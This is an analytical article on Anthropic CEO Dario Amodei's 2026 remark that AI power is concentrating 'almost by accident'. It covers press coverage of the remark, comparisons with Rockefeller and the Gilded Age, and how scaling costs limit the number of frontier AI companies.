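# Dario Amodei's remark that AI power is concentrating "almost by accident"

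## What Amodei said to Nikhil Kamath

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. In February 2026 he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, on Kamath's podcast, that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how far power was concentrating in his own industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". Power concentrates when a small number of companies or people gain a large share of economic influence (over markets and incomes), technical influence (the ability to build the strongest systems) or political influence (over governments and laws). The remark takes up two sentences in a conversation of more than an hour, and it drew notice largely because Amodei is one of the people who hold this power.

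### The speaker, the host and the occasion

Amodei studied physics, took a doctorate in biophysics, did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school and expected to become a professor. In the interview, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he says he had begun to despair of people ever understanding the complexity of proteins when early neural networks made him think that machines might. He worked with the computer scientist Andrew Ng at the Chinese company Baidu, spent a year at Google, and then joined OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. He became its vice president of research and helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He left with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and they founded Anthropic in January 2021.

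Anthropic was still private at the time of the interview. Kamath said it was worth $380 billion or $400 billion, had raised $35 billion, and had revenue of $15 billion that was rising very fast. Amodei did not correct him. Nine months later the company went public, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) gave the valuation as $1.5 trillion. So Amodei expressed his discomfort when Anthropic was worth roughly a quarter of what it was worth by the end of the year.

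Kamath founded the stockbroker Zerodha with his brother Nithin in 2010. It charges low commissions and has more than 10 million clients, according to IANS's *Who is Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of Zerodha*. The same article dates his first podcast, *WTF is*, to March 2023. Amodei appeared on a later series, *People by WTF*. The News Minute, an Indian news site, lists Prime Minister Narendra Modi and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman among Kamath's guests and puts his audience in the hundreds of thousands. Kamath told Amodei that he speaks mainly to aspiring Indian entrepreneurs, and he mostly asked an investor's questions, such as what to build, what to study and which stock to buy. He described himself as an outsider to the competition between AI companies, but mentioned that he was investing in an Indian data-centre business.

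The two men met in Bengaluru. Anthropic listed Amodei as a speaker at a summit for software developers in the city on 16 February, and The National's *AI firm Anthropic opens its first office in India to expand operations* (2026) reported the opening of a Bengaluru office on the same day. They most likely recorded the episode during that visit, although Kamath gives no recording date. He released it on 24 February. Kamath's page for *People by WTF* lists the episode at an hour and nine minutes, and the chapter times place the remark between the sixth and fourteenth minutes.

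### Frontier companies, compute and scaling laws

The "few people" in Amodei's answer lead frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train models at or near the highest level of ability available at the time. Training such a model takes a great deal of computing power, which the industry calls compute. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and companies also need it to run the models for customers.

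Compute matters so much because of the scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as data, compute and model size grow together. Kamath asked for a very simple explanation, and Amodei compared the process to a chemical reaction. A fire needs several ingredients in proportion, and the reaction stops if there is too little of one. In AI the ingredients are data, compute and model size, and the product is intelligence, by which Amodei said he meant measurable abilities such as translating, writing code or correctly answering questions about a story.

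The comparison leaves out the cost of adding more ingredients. Improvement roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in the ingredients reduces the model's prediction error by about the same fraction. A company that wants steady progress therefore has to keep multiplying its ingredients and its spending.

Amodei has believed in this regularity for a long time. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he traces the belief to his first work in AI, at Baidu in late 2014. He told Kamath that GPT-2 gave the first glimmers of the scaling laws in 2019, when many people inside and outside OpenAI did not believe in them at all. He said that he and his allies convinced OpenAI's leaders. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, he had already described two beliefs that set Anthropic's founders apart from most of their colleagues. One was that more compute would keep improving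 models almost without end. The other, as he explained it to Kamath, was that technology of such consequence had to be built "in the right way", and he had not been convinced that OpenAI was serious about that.

### The question and the answer

The remark grew out of small talk. Kamath noticed that Amodei became animated when he explained things and asked whether he had ever taught. Amodei said he had been on track to become a professor but left academia because AI research needed large computing resources, which were mostly in industry. Kamath replied that if AI now determines which industries gain and which lose, and if Anthropic is on top, then Amodei is "probably the most relevant person in the world". He asked whether somebody who had set out to be a teacher was the best equipped for that position.

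Amodei began by disputing the premise. He said that many people are relevant and that the industry has many layers. Some companies make chips, and others make the machines that make chips. Anthropic and others train models, and other companies build applications on top of them. He said governments and civil society also have a say. He hoped that more than "one tiny set of people" would matter, and said Anthropic was trying to broaden the set.

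But Amodei then said the question was fair, and that one way to interpret it was that there is "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies". He said the companies grow very fast and seem likely to "power so much of the economy" in the near future. He then expressed his discomfort, which he said he had voiced in public before.

He then discussed restraints, including Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and government. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, appoints a majority of its board, and he called it "some check on what one single person is doing". He favours regulation that is proactive but "sensible" and does not slow the technology down, because he thinks governments and the people who elect them should have a say in how things go. He closed by describing much of his work as an attempt "to preserve a balance of power against the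 natural grain of this technology".

Amodei never said whether he was the best equipped for his position. He came closest when he admitted that randomness played a part, since a process that involves a good deal of chance cannot be relied on to pick the best person. Kamath had asked about Amodei's own fitness, but Amodei talked mostly about how people come to hold such positions and who can restrain them once they do.

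Kamath asked whether this show of humility was "par for the course" for the head of a for-profit company. He then asked whether regulation would end in regulatory capture (rules that serve the companies they should restrain, often by keeping out rivals), and later whether all this was a bit like rich people saying that capitalism is bad. Amodei answered the doubt about his sincerity by saying that people should judge Anthropic by what it does. He rejected the other two suggestions outright.

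### How far the published wordings agree

Two published versions of the remark differ slightly. In The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei says that he has spoken "openly and publicly" of his discomfort, and the same sentence ends with "almost overnight, almost by accident." Angelo's Fortune article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026), prints "openly, publicly" and makes the ending a separate sentence, "I would say almost overnight, almost by accident." In the transcript, the phrase could be part of what Amodei claims to have said before, while in Angelo's version it sounds more like a judgement he is adding on the spot.

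The transcript has small errors elsewhere (it prints "LTPT" where Amodei must have meant the trust), so the recording is the final authority on exact wording and punctuation. But the main phrases, from "a certain randomness" to "almost by accident", are the same in both texts.

Kamath's own summary is much further from what Amodei said. In his episode notes, Kamath wrote that Amodei "makes the case" that the "absurd" concentration of power in AI is "a massive problem". Amodei said neither "absurd" nor "a massive problem" in his answer, and he hedged at nearly every step: *at least somewhat* uncomfortable, *almost* overnight, *almost* by accident. He has been blunter on other occasions. Earlier the same month, Fortune reported that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with the companies in charge of AI regulating themselves.

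### Three claims in one remark

Amodei expressed discomfort, which nobody can check against data, but he also claimed that power is concentrating, that this is happening fast, and that chance played a large part in it. These factual claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim that power is concentrating is the vaguest of the three, because Amodei did not say which kind of power he meant. His phrase about powering the economy suggests economic power, and refers partly to the future. His remedies, a check on a single person and a say for voters, fit political power better. He offered no figures. Kamath supplied some later in the conversation, but they show that Anthropic had become very large, not that power was concentrating. Concentration depends on the share that a few hold, and a company can grow enormously without gaining share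 if its rivals grow just as fast. If the other layers Amodei listed, including chipmakers, application companies and governments, all have real influence, then a small number of model companies may matter less than it seems, unless those layers are in few hands too.

The interview gives more evidence about speed. Anthropic took about five years from its founding to reach the valuation Kamath quoted, then nine months to reach roughly four times that. Amodei said that five years before the interview, nobody could ask a computer for a one-page essay and get one. But he also dated the first signs of the scaling laws to 2019, and OpenAI's leaders had heard the argument for them well before Anthropic existed. "Almost overnight" fairly describes the money and the public attention, but it fits the idea of scaling less well, since a handful of people had been acting on it for years.

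Chance is the hardest to pin down, because "a certain randomness" could mean a little or a lot. Amodei's own career looks like an example, since he was a biologist who drifted into industry because it had the computers. But he also describes deliberate decisions in the interview. He and his co-founders bet on scaling when many of their colleagues doubted it, and they chose to leave OpenAI. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had a working early version of Claude and chose not to release it, for fear of setting off an arms race. Amodei told Kamath that the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" as a result. If he is right, a deliberate choice helped determine who leads the industry today, though how much that choice mattered may still have depended on luck.

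### Two readings of "by accident"

The phrase "by accident" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a few people were always likely to end up in the lead, and which ones was a matter of luck. Or it could mean that power might have spread widely, but a series of chance events concentrated it among a few people.

The grammar of Amodei's sentence supports the reading about numbers, because "almost by accident" describes the concentration itself. The sentence just before it supports the reading about people, because it places the randomness in how particular individuals come to lead. The end of the answer also supports the reading about people. Amodei implied there that the "natural grain" of AI runs towards concentration. If it does, it is no accident that the leaders are few, and chance only determined who they are. He did not explain in this answer why AI would tend that way. Later in the conversation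 he said that customers care far more about having the best model than about its price, which would tend to favour whichever companies are ahead.

The two readings call for different remedies. If luck determined only who gained power, replacing Amodei or Altman would give someone else the same amount of it, so the remedy is to restrain whoever holds it. If luck also determined how few people gained it, the concentration was less inevitable, and helping new companies enter the market might reverse it.

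On either reading, "accident" could mean that something happened at random or merely that nobody intended it. A traffic jam is accidental only in the second sense, because no driver wants it but anyone who knows the road and the hour can predict it. Amodei ended the interview by telling Kamath that people can often foresee the future of AI by "just extrapolating the simple curve". Someone who had done that in 2019 could perhaps have predicted that only a few companies would be able to pay for the largest models, without knowing which ones.

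## How the press reported it, and the comparison with the Gilded Age

Fortune reported on the interview on 24 February 2026, the day Kamath released it. Amodei had called himself "at least somewhat uncomfortable", but Fortune described his "deep discomfort" in its headline. The reporter, Angelo, opened with the railroad magnates of the Gilded Age, the period in the late nineteenth century when a few industrialists in the United States built very large fortunes and companies. A shorter news item, apparently by the financial news service Benzinga, then attributed a similar comparison to Amodei himself. He made no such comparison when he answered Kamath's question. He had made a related one in an essay a month earlier, but it concerned personal fortunes rather than the power of companies.

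### What Fortune kept, changed and left out

Angelo quoted the remark almost in full, so anyone who reached the fifth paragraph could see how carefully Amodei had hedged. The wording around the quotations is stronger, and near the top Angelo described some of AI's architects, including Amodei, as "deeply uneasy". Amodei's phrase "at least somewhat" sets a minimum, so he may well have felt more than he admitted, but someone who read only the headline would not guess that he had put it so mildly.

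The stronger adjective probably came from Fortune's earlier coverage. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) quoted a phrase that Amodei used in November 2025. Fortune's page for that article is now dated 19 February 2026, five days before Angelo's report.

Angelo also changed Amodei's "certain randomness" to "pure chance", and gave it as part of the reason some AI companies gained so much power. Amodei had left open whether luck decided only which companies became powerful or also how concentrated the power became. A reader who relied on the paraphrase would think Amodei had settled that question.

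The article also omits the beginning of Amodei's answer, where he disputed Kamath's premise, and the end, where he discussed the Long-Term Benefit Trust and regulation. Angelo did include his later insistence that warning about risks is "not in our commercial interest". The article therefore shows Amodei admitting unease and denying that it is marketing, but not proposing any limits on the power of AI companies.

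Angelo added material about money, including the pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their wealth, a Financial Times estimate that AI investment added $550 billion to the fortunes of American technology billionaires in 2025, and the $1 trillion pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for Elon Musk. Angelo also described a trillion-dollar fall in software shares after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a product for office work. All of this is relevant to economic power, and Fortune filed the article under both AI and wealth, but Amodei did not mention anyone's personal wealth in his answer to Kamath.

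Other outlets blended his statements in similar ways. Telecomlive's *Teaser for Nikhil Kamath’s podcast has Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warning* reported Amodei as saying that a small group of leaders, "including himself", should not control the technology's future. That is a fair summary of his general view, but in the transcript he only hopes that more than "one tiny set of people" will matter. The words "including himself" also appear in Rogelberg's headline. CallSphere, a company blog, placed his discomfort about accidental concentration in his January essay. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Concentration of Power (AI)* put "almost overnight and almost by accident" into its account of a television interview from November 2025, three months before he spoke to Kamath. The Kamath interview, the television appearance and the essay are easy to confuse because they express related worries, but they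 differ in what worried Amodei and how strongly he put it.

### How Amodei came to be credited with the comparison

Angelo's opening example was the "Day of Two Noons", 18 November 1883. Until then, American towns had set their clocks by the sun, so noon differed by a few minutes from one town to the next, and railroads struggled to publish timetables. That day, railroad companies in the United States and Canada replaced local times with a few standard zones. In towns where the old time ran ahead of the new, people turned the clocks back after they struck noon and heard them strike it again.

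Angelo took the episode as evidence that industrial giants like Cornelius Vanderbilt "could literally control time itself". But Vanderbilt died in 1877, before the change, and many railroad companies made it together. Congress did not write the time zones into law until 1918.

The item that appears to be Benzinga's is much shorter. Its writer reported that Amodei had compared the growth of AI to earlier periods of extreme corporate concentration, and placed this directly after his words from the podcast, so a reader would assume he had said it to Kamath. In the transcript, Kamath is the one who brings up the industrial past. He describes how the steam engine at first needed a person to operate it, and asks whether India's IT companies will become unnecessary, as the operator did. His story is about jobs, and Amodei replies by discussing which parts of a business AI will leave valuable.

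The mistake probably came from Fortune. Both reports describe a handful of American and Chinese laboratories as dominating AI, quote the essay's phrase about fortunes "well into the trillions", and then mention the founders' pledge and investors' fears for software companies. None of these four points was in Amodei's answer, and a reporter who had only listened to the podcast would be unlikely to add the same four. Most likely the writer condensed Angelo's article and mistook its opening for a summary of Amodei's views.

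That is an inference from the overlap. The writer might instead have been thinking of the essay, in which Amodei discusses the Gilded Age. But the item refers to *corporate* concentration, as Angelo did, while the essay compares rich individuals.

The shorter item is closer to the transcript in one respect, because it describes Amodei as "somewhat uncomfortable" rather than deeply so. But the writer dropped "at least", which makes Amodei sound a little calmer than he was. The writer also said he spoke on the Tuesday when the episode came out, although he and Kamath had probably recorded it about a week earlier. The rest of the item covers other AI news, including $65 million that Meta had spent to support state politicians who favour AI development.

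### Rockefeller in Amodei's essay

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) sets out the dangers he expects from what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies at once. In the part about the economy, he worries that people will lose their jobs and that economic power will end up with very few companies and individuals.

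He begins with growth. Amodei thinks that powerful AI could make the economy grow by 10 to 20% a year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026). He also thinks that a leading AI company might then take in about $3 trillion a year and be worth about $30 trillion. In a footnote he explains the revenue figure. The world's labour is worth about $60 trillion a year, by his estimate. If a company supplied a quarter of that labour, at a fifth of what people cost, it would earn

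$60 trillion × 1/4 × 1/5 = $3 trillion.

The valuation is based on the assumption that investors would pay ten times yearly revenue. Amodei uses it to estimate the personal fortunes in the trillions that both news reports quoted.

Amodei then compares today's wealth with that of John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil and the richest of the Gilded Age industrialists. He puts Rockefeller's fortune at about 2% of American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, and notes that the richest person today has already passed that share. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, identifies this person as Musk, whose fortune was then nearly $700 billion. Amodei argues that wealth has reached this level before AI has had most of its economic effect. He fears "a level of wealth concentration that will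 break society".

Amodei expects the break to be political. He thinks democracy works partly because the economy cannot run without the whole population. If AI does most of the work, ordinary people lose that leverage, and the implicit bargain behind democracy may fail. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees that people will lose this leverage but doubts that any distribution of wealth could restore it. This is a serious objection to Amodei's proposals for progressive taxes and philanthropy, which could keep people comfortable but would not make the economy depend on the population again.

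Amodei also uses the Gilded Age as a positive example. He writes that Rockefeller and the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie felt a strong obligation to society, and that this spirit is now largely missing. He says the leaders of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". The economist Paul Krugman draws the same contrast more harshly in *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses*. He concedes that much of the old philanthropy was public relations, but he thinks it mattered that the industrialists felt they needed it. Citing Forbes, he writes that Musk and the software billionaire Larry Ellison have each given away less than 1% of their fortunes.

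Amodei did compare the age of AI with the age of Rockefeller, but he did so in January and was talking about wealth. His remark to Kamath was about who leads the companies and who can restrain them. Wealth can buy influence, but a person can have a great deal of one and little of the other, and Amodei himself is a good example.

### A fortune as a share of national output

Economists compare fortunes from different centuries by dividing each by the economic output of its time. The Inequality.org article *$55 Billion in Stock Buyback Wealth for Google Oligarchs* uses Forbes's 1918 list of the top American fortunes. Henry Frick, the second-richest American, had $225 million, which was less than 20% of Rockefeller's fortune. Rockefeller must therefore have had more than $1.125 billion, and that amount was 1.5% of American output in 1918, which was roughly $75 billion.

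The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* also puts Rockefeller's fortune at about 1.5% of American output at his peak. The choice of year could account for much of the gap between that figure and Amodei's 2%. American output in the dollars of the day doubled between 1913 and 1918, partly because of wartime inflation, so a fortune that stayed the same size would have halved as a share of output.

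American output is now about $31 trillion a year, so Musk's fortune in January, nearly $700 billion, was about 2.3% of it. Amodei's claim therefore holds whether Rockefeller's share was 1.5% or 2%. By the summer, Musk's rocket company SpaceX had gone public, and the rise of its shares on the first day had taken his fortune to roughly $1.1 trillion by Forbes's count, according to Truthdig's *Musk’s Trillion-Dollar Fortune Is a Stark Warning for Democracy*, which Resilience (2026) also carried on 8 July. That is about 3.5% of output, or roughly twice Rockefeller's share.

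| Fortune | Size in dollars of the time | Share of a year's US output |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller at his peak | more than $1.1 billion (1918) | 1.5% (The Economist) to 2% (Amodei) |
| Musk, January 2026 | nearly $700 billion | about 2.3% |
| Musk, after the SpaceX listing | about $1.1 trillion | about 3.5% |
| Amodei, January 2026 | $3.7 billion | about 0.01% |

These percentages compare a person's accumulated wealth with what a country produces in a single year. Musk's fortune equals 3.5% of annual American output, which does not mean he owns 3.5% of the American economy. His fortune is less than 1% of everything American households own. It also depends heavily on share prices, and nobody with holdings that large could sell them all at the current price. Truthdig's article calls SpaceX's $2 trillion valuation "probably inflated".

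The method used to convert old fortunes into today's dollars matters even more. Krugman wrote in a piece published by the Stone Center (2025) that Rockefeller was probably richer than Musk after adjusting for inflation. But consumer prices have risen only about twentyfold since 1918, which would make Rockefeller's fortune about $25 billion today. The much larger estimates that people cite come from scaling old fortunes by the growth of the whole economy or of total wealth. The Inequality.org article, for example, converts Frick's $225 million into $63.7 billion, a multiple of about 283. Scaling by the economy is better for a question about power because it compares a rich person with the society around him, but it is not an inflation adjustment.

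Musk could be an outlier, but comparisons of larger groups also show greater concentration today. In *Meet the New Bosses*, Krugman compares the five richest Americans of 1918 with the fifteen richest of 2025, because the population has more than tripled. The 2025 group's wealth is much larger, both as a share of output and as a share of total wealth. According to Raw Story's *Economist warns Musk's trillionaire fortune is a 'grave threat' to democracy worldwide*, the economist Gabriel Zucman calculates that the fortunes of the top 0.00001% of Americans, a few dozen people at most, equal 14% of a year's output, a higher concentration than in the original Gilded Age.

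The evidence on wealth therefore supports Amodei's statement about Rockefeller, but it is much weaker evidence about AI. The Economist attributes Musk's standing mainly to cars and rockets, and that of Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, to social media. In another essay, Krugman argues that AI is arriving in an economy that was already more unequal at the top than Rockefeller's. On that view, AI may worsen the concentration, but it did not cause most of it.

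Amodei's own fortune shows that personal wealth is a poor measure of the power he and Kamath were discussing. Fore reports that Forbes put it at $3.7 billion in January, based on a valuation of $183 billion for Anthropic. That implies he owned about 2% of the company. If he still owned 2% when Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion, he would have had about $30 billion, or 0.1% of American output. That estimate is probably too high, since founders' shares shrink as companies raise money, and it is still only a fifteenth of Rockefeller's share of output by The Economist's reckoning. Yet Kamath could plausibly call Amodei the most relevant person in the world, a description nobody would base on a $30 billion fortune.

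The essay's forecast implies that an owner with quite a small stake could reach Rockefeller's level of wealth. Two per cent of a company worth $30 trillion is $600 billion, or about 2% of today's output, which is the share Amodei gives for Rockefeller. However, output would have grown by then, and the founders have promised to give most of their wealth away.

### Standard Oil and the AI companies

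Rockefeller had more than money. He also controlled a market, and here the comparison with AI is much weaker.

Rockefeller incorporated Standard Oil in 1870, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *John D. Rockefeller Was the Richest Person To Ever Live. Period*. About ten years later it refined roughly 90% of American oil. It reached that share by buying rival refiners and negotiating secret discounts from the railroads, which valued its large, regular shipments. The discounts let it ship oil for less than anyone else, which pressured the remaining rivals to sell. Krugman compares Standard Oil's position to the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the world's oil travels, because everyone in the trade had to deal with Rockefeller.

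No AI company has anything like that position. The Economist names five men as the most important in the field, each at a different company: Amodei at Anthropic, Altman at OpenAI, Demis Hassabis at Google, Musk at xAI and Zuckerberg at Meta. Angelo adds the Chinese laboratories. These companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and a customer who dislikes one model can try another, whereas an oil producer in 1880 had hardly any refinery to sell to besides Standard Oil. Even if the AI companies' market shares are very unequal, a market split among five or more rivals is different from one in which a single company holds 90%.

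In 1911 the Supreme Court found that Standard Oil had broken antitrust law and ordered it split into 34 independent companies. The order made sense because one company controlled a market that many could share. The leading AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are already independent and compete with one another. A court could separate Google's AI business from its search engine, but anyone worried that five or six companies together have too much power would need a different remedy.

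Amodei's phrase "almost overnight" fits Rockefeller tolerably well, since he went from incorporating Standard Oil to a near-monopoly in about a decade. The law was far slower. In 1890 Congress passed the antitrust act that the court later applied, but the court did not rule for another 21 years, by which time new oil fields and competitors had already cut the company's share of refining to about two-thirds. If AI companies gain power as quickly or faster, a legal response that slow would come too late to prevent much.

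Rockefeller set out to control oil refining, and he bought rivals and negotiated discounts to do it. Anyone who uses Standard Oil as a precedent for AI is therefore comparing a monopoly that one man built deliberately with a concentration of power that Amodei says is happening "almost by accident."

The likeness is closer in how customers depend on their supplier. Kamath asked what would stop Anthropic from copying a successful application that an entrepreneur in Bengaluru had built on Claude, and said friends at Harvey, a legal AI company, had the same worry about OpenAI. Amodei advised entrepreneurs to find an advantage Anthropic would struggle to match, such as knowledge of biology or financial regulation. He would not promise to stay out of his customers' markets, and cited programming as a field where Anthropic had become a very strong competitor. Standard Oil made a similar move when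 it expanded from refining into pipelines and then into selling oil to the public, where it competed with businesses that relied on it for supplies. An AI customer can at least switch to another supplier, but that helps less if every supplier has the same incentive to move into the customer's business.

The railroads in Angelo's opening are probably a better match for AI than Standard Oil. No single company controlled the whole rail network, and the many companies that ran it competed fiercely on some routes. They still changed how a continent told the time without first needing a legislature's approval. A few competing AI companies could similarly make decisions that everybody else has to live with. But the railroads changed the clocks by formal agreement, and Amodei described no such agreement among AI companies.

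### Control, employment and political influence

The Economist tried to measure tycoons' power by more than their wealth. It looked at 11 waves of technology in the United States over the past 150 years, from railways to the internet, and chose the five people who had done most to control or spread each one. It then scored them on personal wealth, on the revenue, workforce and market value of their companies, and on how firmly they controlled those companies. The scores for control are subjective, and The Economist admits that the data on earlier tycoons are poor, partly because those tycoons often hid their fortunes.

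Henry Ford ranked first. Rockefeller was richer, but in 1925 Ford's company employed about 0.15% of the American population, and his family had owned all of it since he bought out the minority shareholders in 1919. Jeff Bezos of Amazon ranked fourth and Musk eighth. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis ranked in the bottom half. Their companies have relatively few workers, and none of the three controls his company as Ford did. OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis is not the most senior person at Google. Money also constrains them. Ten years after its founding, Ford's company was making about $1 billion a year in today's money, while OpenAI at the same age was far from profitable and still needed investors.

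This is the best evidence against treating Amodei as a new Rockefeller, but it has limits. The Economist measured the earlier tycoons at their peak, and AI's leaders may be years from theirs. It also counted a large workforce as a sign of power. That was reasonable for Ford, since so many families depended on his wages, but the reverse may be true for AI, because much of the worry is that these companies could do a great deal of the economy's work with very few employees. An AI company that replaced a million workers would score no higher on The Economist's measure of employment, however much influence it gained over the industries that used to employ them.

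Political influence is even harder to compare. Some Gilded Age magnates and their successors had kinds of power that no AI executive has today. When the financial system was close to collapse in 1907, the banker J. P. Morgan in effect acted as a central bank, and Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 partly to avoid relying on one man again. Andrew Mellon served as treasury secretary while still running one of the country's largest industrial empires.

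Today's rich have more money to spend on politics. Krugman cites a New York Times analysis in which 300 billionaires supplied 19% of all political contributions in the 2024 election. He also points to media ownership, such as Musk's purchase of Twitter and Ellison's of CBS. He concludes from this that great wealth corrupts politics more deeply now than it did in the Gilded Age. But most of the 300 have nothing to do with AI, so his figures describe the influence of wealth in general.

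The AI companies' influence comes more from what they make. The American military uses their tools, and one of Anthropic's models is so good at hacking that it alarmed policymakers, as The Economist notes. A government that depends on such a model, or fears it, has to deal with the company that built it, even if its founder's fortune is small. Rockefeller had a comparable hold over people who needed oil, but his companies also needed workers to drill, refine and transport it. Carnegie's steel mills needed workers too, and when they went on strike, Carnegie used violence to suppress them. If Amodei is right that AI will eventually do most of the work, its owners would have less to fear from a strike than Carnegie did.

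## Amodei's position: chance picks the leaders and the technology keeps them few

Amodei has never set out a full theory of why power is concentrating in AI. He has commented on it in interviews, an essay and a long social media post, usually in a sentence or two. His statements from November 2025 to September 2026 fit a fairly simple explanation: frontier AI is so expensive that only a few companies can keep up, and luck played a large part in determining which companies and people those are. He has said something close to each half of this but has not combined them, so the explanation is an interpretation of his statements.

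### What he said from November 2025 to September 2026

In November 2025 Amodei told Anderson Cooper, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with decisions about AI "being made by a few companies, by a few people". Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to test their products for safety, so the companies largely policed themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Rogelberg reports that Cooper then asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", and Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He was talking about a kind of political power, since private individuals were making choices for the public without a mandate. He proposed regulation as the remedy but did not explain how so few people had come to make these choices.

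Three months later, he gave Kamath part of an explanation when he mentioned "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading the companies. His tone was milder ("at least somewhat uncomfortable"), but he now objected to the amount of power the companies had as well as to particular decisions.

In June 2026 Amodei extended the worry to governments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that some Gilded Age companies, and the East India Company in Britain, became powerful enough to capture the state or act like one. A news item had credited this comparison to him too early, in February. He concludes that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and that each needs checks. In the same month an interviewer asked him why the American government should not take over Anthropic. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms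 he can be fired as CEO*, he replied that governments had built, or helped to build, almost every earlier technology of this importance. He said that AI was the first to come mainly from private companies, and that he would not have chosen that.

Amodei's clearest statement about causes came on 15 August, in an X post answering an investor's criticism of Anthropic's views on regulation. He wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", and attributed this to "the extreme implications of the scaling laws" rather than to regulation. He thought open-weight models, which anyone with enough compute can run and modify, would help only somewhat, because they shift power towards whoever has the most chips. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) presents the structural claim as a concession. The claim also helps his case for regulation,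 because if the technology concentrates power by itself, leaving it alone will not spread that power. He argued that fair institutions can spread it because they "vest power in ideas rather than people", and gave the example of courts, which protect vulnerable individuals better than a mob does.

Amodei's structural claim is that AI tends to concentrate economic power. He distinguishes this from a future in which only one or a few companies exist (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Millions of businesses could survive and still depend on a handful of AI companies.

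On 13 September CBS broadcast another interview with Amodei, by Jo Ling Kent on *Sunday Morning*. He called for AI development to slow down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In a passage posted the same day by the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026), Amodei says he has always found it "very strange" for a private company to be building AI, and that "the government and the public needs to have a stake". He more likely meant a say in what AI companies do than shares in them, because he went straight on to say that this was why Anthropic had supported regulation. Bolt (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* that he preferred joint governance to government control alone.

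Throughout these ten months Amodei said that too few people had too much influence over AI, that he was one of them, and that regulation should be part of the answer. His explanation for the concentration changed. He gave no cause in November, attributed it to randomness in February, and attributed it to scaling laws in August. His objection also grew. In November he was troubled that a few companies made the decisions, and by September he found it strange that private companies were building AI at all. More competition would not answer the September objection, because the companies would still be private.

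### "By accident" and "structurally"

Amodei's remarks in February and August appear to contradict each other, because concentration that results from how the technology works hardly looks like an accident. He probably didn't change his mind in between, since he already had a structural explanation when he spoke to Kamath about accident. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released the week before Amodei visited Bengaluru, Amodei predicts that AI will have "three, maybe four" main companies because entering the industry costs so much.

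The two statements are compatible if scaling laws determine how many companies lead in AI and chance played a large part in determining which ones. Similarly, a lottery's rules can fix the number of winners, but nobody knows before the draw who they will be.

The phrase "almost by accident" means that nobody planned the concentration, not that it happened at random. The researchers who noticed the scaling laws were trying to find out what makes models better, and the high cost of staying competitive followed from what they found.

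### From scaling laws to a small number of companies

Amodei's argument depends on how the cost of developing large models compares with what each company can earn, and on how often the company has to pay it. High cost alone isn't enough to keep the number of companies small. Cars and aircraft are both expensive to develop, but there are many more carmakers than makers of large airliners.

Under the scaling laws, steady improvement requires repeatedly multiplying compute. In April 2024 Amodei said that training a frontier model cost about $100 million, that models then in development would cost about $1 billion, and that a single training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. That would be a fifty- to hundredfold increase in about two years. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites his estimates, though it argues against much of his outlook.

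A company pays to train a model before it can sell the model. Amodei used made-up figures to show Patel the effect. A model costs $1 billion to train one year. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But in that second year the company also spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion that year even though its current model is profitable. Only a company with patient investors, or with another business to cover the losses, can sustain this for long.

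A company also has to keep paying to train new models. Amodei told Patel that one that stopped would fall behind and lose its customers. He told Kamath that customers want the best model and care little about price. A model that was the best in the world two years ago has far less to offer, at least to such customers, whereas an oil refinery built in 1880 could still sell kerosene in 1890 at much the same price as a newer one.

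Amodei compared the outcome with cloud computing, where three or four companies dominate the business of renting out computing power from data centres. A newcomer needs perhaps $100 billion and a great deal of skill, and its entry cuts everyone's profits, including its own. He contrasted this with Facebook, which he thinks became a monopoly through network effects. People join a social network because their friends are on it, so the largest one keeps attracting more users. He does not expect a monopoly in AI, because the barrier to entry is cost and because the models have different strengths.

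### How many companies can pay for training: an illustration

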